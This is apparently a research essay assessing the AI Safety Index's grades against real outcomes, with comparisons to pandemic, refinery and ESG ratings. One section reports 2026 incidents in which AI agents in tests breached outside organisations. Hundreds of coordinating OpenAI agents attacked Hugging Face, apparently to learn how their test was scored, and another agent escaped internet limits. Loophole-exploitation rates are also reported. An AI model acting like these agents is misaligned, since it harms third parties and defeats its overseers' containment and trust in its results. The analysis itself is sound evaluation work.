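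The B- may well be right as an overall grade for Anthropic's framework. A promise to pause is one provision among dozens, and better analysis and governance can offset its loss in an average score. But they are a much weaker substitute for it when a company has a model it can't make safe and has to decide whether to stop.

### Models that reached outside systems

The incidents of 2026 test something closer to preparedness itself, which is whether companies can keep their models within the limits they set:

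- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations, in incidents dating back to April.
- Google confirmed in September that one of its models had reached outside systems in May.
- OpenAI had two cases. Its models reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and broke into Hugging Face in July.
- Meta disclosed a case of its own in August.

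The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented incident. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which also tests models for OpenAI, published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the main aim was probably to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

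The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's report, the company did not find until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's monitor for its standard internal coding agents may not have covered agents in a hacking test.

Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests, which the company said it had misconfigured. One of the models involved was Claude Opus 4.7, the model described in the Index's Risk Assessment sheets. Reviewers had given Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each in Risk Assessment, partly for the range of their tests. None of the domain's six indicators specifically measures whether a company can contain a model while testing it, so a company can earn credit for running more hacking tests even if it runs them unsafely.

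The Anthropic and Google cases began before the evidence cut-off of 3 June, but neither was public, so the reviewers couldn't take them into account. OpenAI's two cases came too late to appear in the sheets the reviewers received that day. Even an honest company couldn't have reported a breach in the survey before noticing it. The dates alone don't show how much of the delay in each case was due to slow detection and how much to slow disclosure.

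Earlier disclosure would probably have changed the overall grades very little. If reviewers had lowered Anthropic's Current Harms score by a full letter, its overall score would have dropped from 2.66 to 2.49, which is still a C+. The same cut would have lowered Google DeepMind's score from 2.01 to 1.84, and its grade from a C to a C-.

### Why the best-graded companies have the most known incidents

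If incidents like these had struck four of the nine companies at random, the chance of hitting exactly the four with the highest grades would be 1 in 126, so the pattern is probably not a coincidence. But it doesn't show that good grades make companies careless, or that xAI and Mistral are better at controlling their models.

The number of known incidents at a company depends on several things besides its safeguards:

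known incidents = amount of agent use × incidents per unit of use × share detected × share disclosed

A careful company might run agents ten times as much as a careless one and have two incidents over the same period in which the careless one has one. If the careful company detects 90 per cent of its incidents and discloses 90 per cent of those, while the careless company detects 30 per cent and discloses 20 per cent of those, the public will learn on average of 1.62 incidents at the careful company and 0.06 at the careless one. The careful company will appear to have 27 times as many incidents, though its agents fail only a fifth as often for the same amount of use.

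These figures are invented, but the leading companies do run the most capable agents, test them more and disclose more about them. A weak model that tries to break into another company's system will usually fail, and its developer may never notice the attempt. No known incident involving the five lower-graded companies is comparable to the break-in at Hugging Face. The closest is the case of the Alibaba Cloud agent that acted without permission.

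None of this excuses the failures, and OpenAI's thorough testing of its models did not help Hugging Face. The incidents are strong evidence that even the leading companies couldn't reliably contain the systems they had already built, let alone more capable ones. That fits the low grades in Existential Safety, but it only weakly supports the panel's judgment, because almost any accident will seem to vindicate a panel that gives every company low grades.

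The institute's written findings were more specific than its grades. Its warning about the risks of models in internal use holds up fairly well, because the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Earlier outside testing might have revealed what the agents could do, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack, which happened during a test. But the warning didn't cover how a company should protect other people from its experiments.

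### What the companies did afterwards

How a company responds to an incident is also evidence of preparedness, because no safeguard works every time and a company that can stop quickly will do less damage. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also commissioned outside reports on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

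Both companies paused without waiting for their competitors. Reviewers had criticised both over the previous year for weakening their promises to pause, so this suggests that a pledge's wording is a limited guide to what a company will do. But the pauses were short and followed public embarrassment. They don't show that either company would stop for months because a test had revealed a dangerous capability, which is closer to what the old pledges covered.

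The first pause also didn't prevent a second failure. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. A second failure two months after the first suggests that OpenAI's containment is weak, though the broader pause is good evidence that the company can stop work when it wants to.

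OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model is probably the best evidence. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In this case OpenAI found the problem before the public did. Its earlier failures may have made it easier to shelve the model, but learning from failures is part of being prepared.

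The Index can account for responses like these because its indicator on serious incidents covers how a company reacted as well as what went wrong. Reviewers will have to decide how much a good response should offset a bad failure. If they give no credit for the response, companies will have less reason to disclose incidents, but if they give too much, a company that handles an accident well could get a higher grade than if it had avoided the accident.

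### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use grades that reviewers gave before the events, and would define in advance which events count, such as "a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers" or "the company weakens a published commitment". Otherwise, whoever runs the test could easily choose events that make the grades look good or bad.

Every company would also need a similar chance of being caught. Weakened commitments meet this condition well because anyone can compare two versions of a public document, though the test would have to leave out companies that never made a commitment. Incidents meet it much less well, unless companies have to report them and someone checks that they do. Researchers would also have to adjust incident counts for how much each company uses its agents, and companies don't publish that figure.

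Another approach is to give all companies' models the same tasks, as Gray Swan did for the tracker it launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often models exploit loopholes to get a good score, which is related to what METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after. Whitehead reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8 per cent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Open models from Z.ai were also among the worst.

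These results fit the Summer 2026 grades fairly well, with the clear exception of Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok. They test the grades better than the list of known incidents does, because no company could improve its result by keeping quiet about incidents. However, Gray Swan tested newer models than the Index did, and OpenAI may have improved its models because of the incidents. A model's behaviour on set tasks also can't show whether its developer would detect and stop a real break-in.

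The grades should also have to outperform a simple alternative, such as ranking companies by model capability. Capability alone would probably have identified most of the companies with known incidents in 2026. If the grades predicted failures per hour of agent use no better than capability did, they would add little to what a buyer could learn from a capability leaderboard.

Reviewers could make the test more precise by giving probabilities along with their letters. Each might estimate, for example, the chance that OpenAI will weaken its framework within a year. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average of:

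(forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A reviewer who gave a 20 per cent chance to something that then happened would score 0.64, and one who gave it 80 per cent would score 0.04. Always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. Letter grades can't be scored this way because nobody has said what chance of failure a C+ implies.

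Even a well-designed test would take years. If four of nine companies had an incident and all four were the lowest graded, that would be good evidence for the grades, because the probability of it happening by chance is 1 in 126. But if only three of the four were among the lowest graded, the probability of a result at least that good would be 21 in 126, or 17 per cent, so a single exception would make the evidence unconvincing. Pooling several years and several kinds of event would help, but less than the number of forecasts suggests, because the outcomes aren't independent. Companies now make their commitments depend on one another, so when one weakens its safeguards, others may follow.

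## How did preparedness ratings in other fields fare when tested?

Collecting enough events to test the AI Safety Index will take years, but the COVID-19 pandemic has already tested a similar rating in public health. In October 2019, experts published scores for how well 195 countries could handle an epidemic, and within months COVID-19 had reached nearly all of them.

### The Global Health Security Index

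The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced these scores, known as the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. Its structure resembles that of the AI Safety Index. Answers to 140 questions about each country fed into 85 sub-indicators, 34 indicators and six categories. Five categories cover prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers wider conditions, such as government effectiveness and public confidence in government. Each country received a score from 0 to 100, and those with at least 66.7 counted as "most prepared".

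The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index with a score of 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9, against an average of 40.2. The US had the best score in four of the six categories, including 98.2 for detection, but ranked 19th for risk environment. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* that the index's makers relied entirely on public information and did not consult the officials who would run each country's emergency response.

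Data on diseases that were already common gave the GHS Index scores some support. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe their earlier research, using pre-pandemic data, in which the share of a country's deaths due to communicable diseases fell by 4.8 per cent for every 10 points it gained on the index.

COVID-19 seemed to discredit the ranking. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) noted that by late 2021 the US had the highest death toll in the world, at more than 700,000. The UK had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its government's chief scientific adviser had suggested would be a "good outcome". These totals partly reflect the size of the two countries, so a proper test has to compare deaths per capita.

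### The first tests

Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, on how they had handled COVID-19 as of 15 May 2020. They averaged each country's ranks on reported cases per million people, reported deaths per million people, tests per thousand people, and recoveries as a share of cases. New Zealand, which had tied for 35th place in the GHS Index, came first. The US came 32nd and the UK 35th. The Netherlands, which had placed third in the GHS Index, came last. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries with better preparedness scores tended to do worse.

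The combined ranking has faults. New Zealand's recorded recovery rate was an impossible 124 per cent, and the UK's was 0.45 per cent, probably because records were missing. The ranking also counts tests, which measure effort rather than harm. But the two top-rated countries did badly on deaths alone too, with the US 29th and the UK 33rd, so these faults don't explain their poor results.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) tested both ratings named in its title. The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary assessment that countries undergo as part of the World Health Organization's monitoring. The two ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.82), but countries that scored well on either tended to have more reported deaths per million (correlations of 0.31 and 0.37). In a fuller statistical model, neither rating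 predicted deaths up to 1 July 2020, but the age of the population did. Each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over raised the expected death rate by 10 per cent.

The two health ratings were highly correlated and may both have measured the same thing well, but that thing didn't determine how many people died in the first half of 2020. Agreement between AI ratings could be misleading in the same way.

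Other researchers looked hard for a better result. The health researcher Joseph Dieleman says in Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong* that he and his colleagues "tortured the data looking for a relationship."

### Correcting the death counts

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, argued that the earlier studies had used a misleading outcome. A country that does little testing and rarely establishes causes of death will report few COVID-19 deaths, however many occur. Richer countries also tend to have older populations, and the disease is much deadlier for old people.

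To get around under-reporting, the researchers used excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal for the period. They then adjusted for age:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

In an invented example, the American rate is 1 death per thousand people under 65 and 10 per thousand people over 65. Two countries each have 10 million people and 20,000 excess deaths. In the older country, 2 million people are over 65, so its expected deaths are 8,000 + 20,000 = 28,000 and its ratio of excess to expected deaths is 0.71. In the younger country, 400,000 people are over 65, so its expected deaths are 9,600 + 4,000 = 13,600 and its ratio is 1.47. By this measure the younger country did about twice as badly, although both countries had the same number of excess deaths per person.

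Ledesma and colleagues applied this method to 183 countries for 2020 and 2021. The correlation between GHS scores and excess death rates was +0.11 before they adjusted for age and −0.39 afterwards, so after the adjustment, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess death rates. With national income held constant, a country that scored five points higher had a ratio 0.21 lower on average, compared with a worldwide average ratio of 1.79.

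*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that, with income held constant, a 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with a 3 per cent higher reported death rate 300 days after a country's first case. After correction for missing deaths, the death rate was 7 per cent lower, and after a further adjustment for age it was 10 per cent lower. Only the last difference was close to statistical significance.

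The results also depend on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between their preparedness scores and death rates was +0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

### How solid is the protective effect?

Ledesma and colleagues used death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. For countries with low GHS scores, the institute's estimates were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. The researchers suspect that the other two sources rely too heavily on official COVID-19 counts, which would understate deaths in badly prepared countries. That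 is plausible, but all three sources used statistical models to estimate deaths in most of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, so the evidence for a protective effect depends partly on which model is more accurate.

Three of the eight researchers also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped make the GHS Index, though the team declared no competing interests. The team published the unfavourable results along with the favourable ones, which makes their study more credible. They mainly used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after the pandemic began, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. The US still ranked first in 2021, although its mortality ratio was the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries.

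Boyd and colleagues analyzed the 2019 scores for 47 islands separately from those for 142 other places, controlling for income and government corruption. Outside the islands, higher scores predicted fewer deaths. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher would predict about 27 fewer. On the islands, which include the UK in this study, the scores did not predict deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many could close their borders effectively.

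| Test | Countries | Outcome | Countries with better scores did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey and colleagues | 36 OECD members | Cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, May 2020 | Worse |
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide | Reported deaths, first half of 2020 | Worse, but no clear difference in the fuller model |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | Reported deaths, July 2021 | Better |
| Ledesma and colleagues, main estimates | 183 | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | Better |
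| Ledesma and colleagues, WHO or *Economist* estimates | Worldwide | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | No clear difference |
| Boyd and colleagues, non-islands | 142 | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | Better |
| Boyd and colleagues, islands | 47 | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | No clear difference |

The later studies are better than the early ones because they correct for how fully countries counted their deaths and how old their populations were, neither of which should count against a country. But the researchers made these corrections after it was well known that the simple comparison had reflected badly on the GHS Index. If the index's makers had specified in 2019 which deaths to count, over what period and with what adjustments, the result would have been much harder to dispute in either direction.

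### Which part of the score mattered?

In the Ledesma study, the risk environment category had by far the strongest correlation with deaths (−0.59). It was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of estimates. Some indicators closer to emergency planning had much weaker correlations: −0.12 for practising response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations, neither statistically significant.

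The researchers tested each category separately and controlled only for income, so their results can't show whether good detection or planning saves lives independently of how well a country is governed. The GHS Index may have predicted deaths mainly because it included a measure of government quality.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend preparedness ratings as a way to find gaps a country must fill. They argue that filling these gaps is necessary but not sufficient for a good response, because political leaders still have to use the capacity they have, and people have to trust them enough to cooperate. On this view, America's high score could have accurately reflected resources that its leaders used badly.

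This defence is reasonable, but it can be tested, because countries that lack a necessary capacity should do badly. New Zealand ranked 107th for detection and reporting in 2019 and Iceland 104th, yet both had among the lowest mortality ratios in the world. Detection may still be necessary for countries that can't control their borders as easily, but a rater who calls something a gap should be able to say what could make up for it.

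### What carries over from countries to AI developers

The AI Safety Index also relies mostly on public information, and the best-graded AI companies have the most known failures. A simple count of AI incidents in 2026 would probably repeat the early COVID-19 result, in which high grades predicted more harm. Epidemiologists could correct their comparison because they had population figures and estimates of uncounted deaths, but nobody outside the AI companies has the equivalent data.

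The small number of companies is an even bigger obstacle. A correlation of −0.39 was very unlikely to be a coincidence across 183 countries, but among nine companies, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 30 per cent of the time. Even if the AI Safety Index predicted outcomes as well as the GHS Index, one comparison of the companies probably wouldn't show it.

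Companies can also have a capacity without using it. OpenAI's safety advisers can identify a danger, but its leaders decide whether to act. The AI Safety Index covers company structure and whistleblowing, but it doesn't directly measure how well leaders make difficult decisions. Stoto and colleagues say countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders. A rater of companies has more freedom to grade leadership, though the grades would be very subjective.

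The comparison fails in one important respect, because COVID-19 reached most countries from outside, whereas an AI developer creates the danger it has to manage. A developer can avoid much of the risk from its own systems by not building the most dangerous ones, somewhat as islands avoided deaths by keeping the virus out, but that wouldn't protect anyone from other developers' systems. A country's poor response also mainly affects its own death rate, while an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, including the staff of the best-prepared company.

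### Injury rates at Texas City

Pandemics cause enough deaths to compare. Where disasters are rarer, managers often look at smaller accidents instead, as the oil company BP did at its American refineries. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review. BP formed and funded an 11-member panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, which examined all five of the company's US refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety, which mostly concerns accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which concerns the plant itself, including preventing leaks, fires and explosions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

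BP had greatly improved its personal safety record before the explosion. The panel concluded that the company had mistaken its improving injury rates for "an indication of acceptable process safety performance", as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

Injury rates can be a poor guide to the risk of explosions because the two have different causes. Handrails prevent falls, for example, but don't stop pipes from corroding. Suppose a hypothetical refinery halves its injuries from 100 a year to 50, while poor maintenance doubles the yearly chance of a major explosion from 2 to 4 per cent. The chance of no major explosion in the next five years is still 0.96^5, or 82 per cent, so managers would most likely see five years of excellent safety figures despite the higher risk.

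Oil & Gas Journal's *Asset-performance management helps US refiners comply with Baker Report* claims manufacturers have learned that emphasising process safety improves personal safety, but that emphasising personal safety doesn't necessarily improve process safety.

Better warning signs were available. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* describes the ABS Consulting findings on which the panel based its report. The consultants found that staff had ignored thinning in critical pipes and had tested equipment late or improperly. Employees understood little of the dangers, and the company had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries.

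Hindsight makes such signs look more decisive than they were. All five refineries shared these problems, but only Texas City had the 2005 explosion, so the problems can't explain why it happened there. But they bear directly on how an explosion starts, which makes them much better evidence of explosion risk than the number of people who slipped. The Department of Energy (2007) considered the findings relevant enough to issue an advisory for its own facilities.

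A score on the Current Harms benchmarks is the AI company's equivalent of an injury rate. A company could greatly reduce offensive answers and privacy breaches while becoming worse at containing its agents. BP's experience weakens the case for treating a good record on ordinary harms as evidence of preparedness for extreme ones, especially where different teams and safeguards handle the two.

A small incident is still relevant to a rating if it shares a cause with the disaster the rater is worried about. For example, when an AI agent gets past the limits on its internet access and does little damage, the event is more like a near miss at a refinery than a fall on the stairs, because the same weakness could let a more capable agent do far more damage.

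It is harder to judge which warning signs matter for AI than for refineries. Engineers know how a thinning pipe can lead to a fire, and they can measure the pipe's thickness. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a company might lose control of a system far more capable than today's, so a rater could choose sensible warning signs and still miss the one that mattered. The refinery panel also had a consultant's findings on maintenance inside BP's plants, but the AI Safety Index's reviewers have nothing similar.

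### Disagreement between ESG ratings

Investors use ESG ratings to judge companies' environmental, social and governance conduct. Like the AI Safety Index, these ratings combine many subjects into one score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2019) compared the ratings of five prominent agencies and found an average correlation of 0.61, as MIT Sloan reported. One agency's scores would therefore account for only about 37 per cent of the variation in another's (0.61²).

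Berg and his co-authors divided the disagreement into differences in scope (which subjects an agency includes), measurement (how it scores a company on each subject), and weight (how much each subject counts).

In an invented example, one agency gives a company 8 out of 10 for emissions and 4 for labour conditions, for an average of 6. A second agency has a wider scope that includes lobbying, for which the company gets 3, and this lowers the average to 5. The second agency also measures emissions differently and gives the company 5 instead of 8, which lowers the average to 4. It then gives lobbying double weight, which lowers the score to 3.75. Scope and measurement each account for 1 point of the 2.25-point difference, and weight accounts for 0.25.

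In the version published in 2022, Berg and colleagues used data from six agencies. They attributed 56 per cent of the disagreement to measurement (how well companies were doing on the same subjects), 38 per cent to scope (which subjects to include) and 6 per cent to weight (how much each subject should count).

AI ratings differ in all three ways. SaferAI has a narrower scope because it focuses on frameworks, and it gave Anthropic a different security score from AI Lab Watch because the two measure security differently. The raters also use different weights, but these probably matter less than one would expect from the arguments about them. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic had the highest letter grade in every domain, alone or tied with OpenAI, so few reasonable sets of weights would put another company first.

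Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company on specific subjects. A similar effect could help explain why the same three AI companies lead every domain of the AI Safety Index. The ESG result shows that professional raters are prone to this error, but not that the Index's reviewers made it. Testing for it would require the reviewers' individual grades, which are confidential.

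Although ESG raters disagree, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found some signal in their scores, especially in the scores' relationship with stock returns. They oppose requiring all agencies to use one method, because that would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sees more benefit in standardising what companies disclose. Standard disclosures would also help in rating AI companies, since raters could still interpret the evidence differently but wouldn't have to guess what a blank entry means.

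Averaging several ESG ratings can cancel out some errors, as long as the agencies make different ones. Averaging would help less with the AI ratings, which share much of their evidence. Nine companies are also far too few to reliably tell how much of the disagreement between the AI ratings comes from differences in scope, measurement and weight.

Berg expects ESG agencies to keep disagreeing because their scores, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. The overall grade in the AI Safety Index has the same problem, since it combines watermarks, whistleblowing and plans for superintelligence. Existential Safety is different in principle, because raters who disagree about whether a company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe are disagreeing about a matter of fact, even if nobody can settle it before a catastrophe happens.

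## Do companies become safer because they are graded?

Ratings get AI companies to publish more, but there is little evidence so far that they make companies safer. The Future of Life Institute expects grades to work through reputation, because companies that see their grades next to their competitors' will want better ones. The institute encourages this comparison in its publicity, and announced the Summer 2025 results under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The press also spreads the grades. Kulp described the Winter 2025 edition as a report card that companies would not want to display.

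It is hard to know what a company would have done without the grade, because new laws, journalists and customers were often pushing it in the same direction.

### Who answers the survey

The survey is a good place to look for an effect of grading, because companies have little reason to answer it except the Index. Five of eight companies answered it for Winter 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. Five of nine answered for Summer 2026, when Meta responded and xAI did not. Among the eight companies in both editions, the number that answered didn't change.

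Cumming called the Winter 2025 response "a win for transparency" and said five companies had taken part for the first time. But that edition's progress notes mention completing the survey only for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the other three had probably answered before.

Max Tegmark, chair of the institute that publishes the Index, told Axios that there had been almost no interest at first, and that the companies' participation "shows that they care". He also said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may know this from people at the companies, but the article gives no example of a decision that changed.

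The Winter 2025 edition advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the three companies that hadn't answered its survey, to complete the next one, but only Meta did. Kulp's headline had singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their bad grades, yet DeepSeek still didn't answer and xAI, which had answered before, stopped. Bad publicity may have persuaded Meta, but it didn't have the same effect on the other two.

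Meta also had a more direct incentive, because answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, going from zero to full marks on the survey would add 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 = 0.07 points to a company's overall score, about a third of Meta's 0.22-point rise. Reviewers also learned details from Meta's answers, such as what its whistleblowing policy contains. Meta may therefore have earned part of its higher score without changing how it works.

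### Which advice companies took

The Future of Life Institute gave each company a list of recommended improvements in December 2025. The July 2026 edition shows what became of some of them:

| Advice in December 2025 | Companies | Position in the July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the survey | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Only Meta had |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None had |
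| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None had |
| Do better on safety benchmarks | Alibaba Cloud | Results were "stronger-than-expected" |
| Be more cautious about releasing model weights | Meta | Its flagship model was closed |
| Make danger thresholds measurable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute repeated the advice to all three |

Anthropic also published its whistleblowing policy, keeping a promise noted in the December edition. But California had already passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, so the Index wasn't the only reason to publish.

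Meta's change on model weights is no easier to attribute to grading. Llama 4, its flagship in 2025, was an open model. Krishan (2026) pointed out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that by July 2026 the four top-ranked companies all had closed models. Meta may have become more cautious, but a closed model is also easier to charge for.

Laws are a particularly plausible cause of the changes to safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute itself says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The three Chinese companies, which had the institute's advice but not the same legal pressure, published no frameworks.

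One of Google DeepMind's improvements shows how the influence of the institute's Index overlaps with that of the EU's code of practice. The institute praised the company for adding manipulation to its framework. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had already linked that addition to the code, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote that paper, also helped write the code, so he isn't a neutral judge of its influence, but the addition does closely match the code. The institute also says that its Index's domains echo the code, so a company that complied with the code would tend to get better grades even if nobody there had read the Index.

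The next edition will have a similar problem with outside audits. If more companies hire auditors, the most obvious explanation will be the White House's deadline of 31 December 2026, which Hashim and colleagues reported.

The Index has had less success with changes that could make a company lose its lead. While the institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause. Even the people who run the Index evidently don't think reputation will be enough. Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race", and that only binding standards for everyone could work. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the Index, expects companies to keep taking back their promises.

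### Three editions of Stanford's transparency index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a related rating with a longer record, set out to encourage developers of large AI models to disclose more. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Each company can respond before publication.

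| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Average for the six companies in all three editions | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted their own reports | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators unchanged from the previous edition | – | 100 | 9 |

The 2023 scores came from the researchers' own searches of public information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. The average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Some of the 21-point rise may reflect public information that the earlier searches missed, but much of it came from companies disclosing new information because the researchers asked. This is good evidence that a rating can change what AI companies publish. The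 researchers claim only that their index "likely contributes" to improvements, because companies rarely explain why they change. The response also varied widely between companies, with AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

The average then fell to 41, for several reasons. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators and made some of the old ones stricter. Previously, a developer could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The mix of companies also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI included for the first time. For the six companies in all three editions, the average fell by 11 points rather than 17 and was still higher than in 2023.

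Fewer companies cooperated, too. Only seven of the 23 contacted submitted reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the researchers had to write. Reluctant companies may be more secretive, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, which was much smaller on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. On those, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Discussing the initial scores with the researchers also raised companies' scores by almost 10 points on average. A low score can therefore mean that a company put little effort into the process.

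But some of the fall was real, despite two years of public scoring. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31.

The largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information before they buy. But Amazon has the same kind of customers and scored 39, so customer demand can't be the full explanation.

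### A rating that changed products

Bommasani and colleagues describe a case in which rated companies improved their products. Researchers reported in 2018 that facial recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. About a year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The original three had considerably reduced their gaps, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as those three had in the first study.

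The comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes this evidence unusually convincing, because industry-wide progress should have helped all five companies. The researchers also tested the systems directly, so a company couldn't improve its result by publishing a policy. But unlike a company's ability to control a system that doesn't exist yet, this flaw was something engineers could fix and anyone could check within a year.

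Bommasani and colleagues also cite Kogen's study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which rated 26 large technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read internal documents from the index and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. A similar study of AI companies could test Tegmark's claim about internal discussions.

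### When an indicator becomes a target

A measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose that four of ten companies are careful, and that three of the careful ones and one of the careless ones publish a whistleblowing policy. A company with a published policy then has a 75 per cent chance of being careful. Now suppose that an index starts giving credit for publishing, and all four careful companies and five of the six careless ones do so. Scores rise although no company has become more careful, and the chance that a company with a published policy is careful falls to four in nine, or 44 per cent, barely above the 40 per cent for all ten companies.

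The indicator would still have some use, because the one company that hasn't published is certainly careless. An indicator that is easy to satisfy can identify the worst companies long after it stops distinguishing among the rest.

The problem is most serious where a document is only evidence of what the index is trying to measure. Almost all of IBM's answers for the 2025 transparency index copied the format of the researchers' sample answers, but IBM also revealed real information, including that its model had cost about $10 million to build. That is what a transparency index is for. A safety index needs to know whether the company acts on what it writes:

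| A company can do this by writing or signing something | This costs much more |
|---|---|
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Protect an employee who embarrasses the company |
| Publish a safety framework | Hold back a profitable model because of it |
| Sign a voluntary commitment | Keep it when competitors don't |
| Describe its security measures | Stop a capable attacker from stealing the weights |

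Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, and that some had made new disclosures because of the transparency index. This is progress on disclosure, but the researchers didn't test whether the models had become harder to steal.

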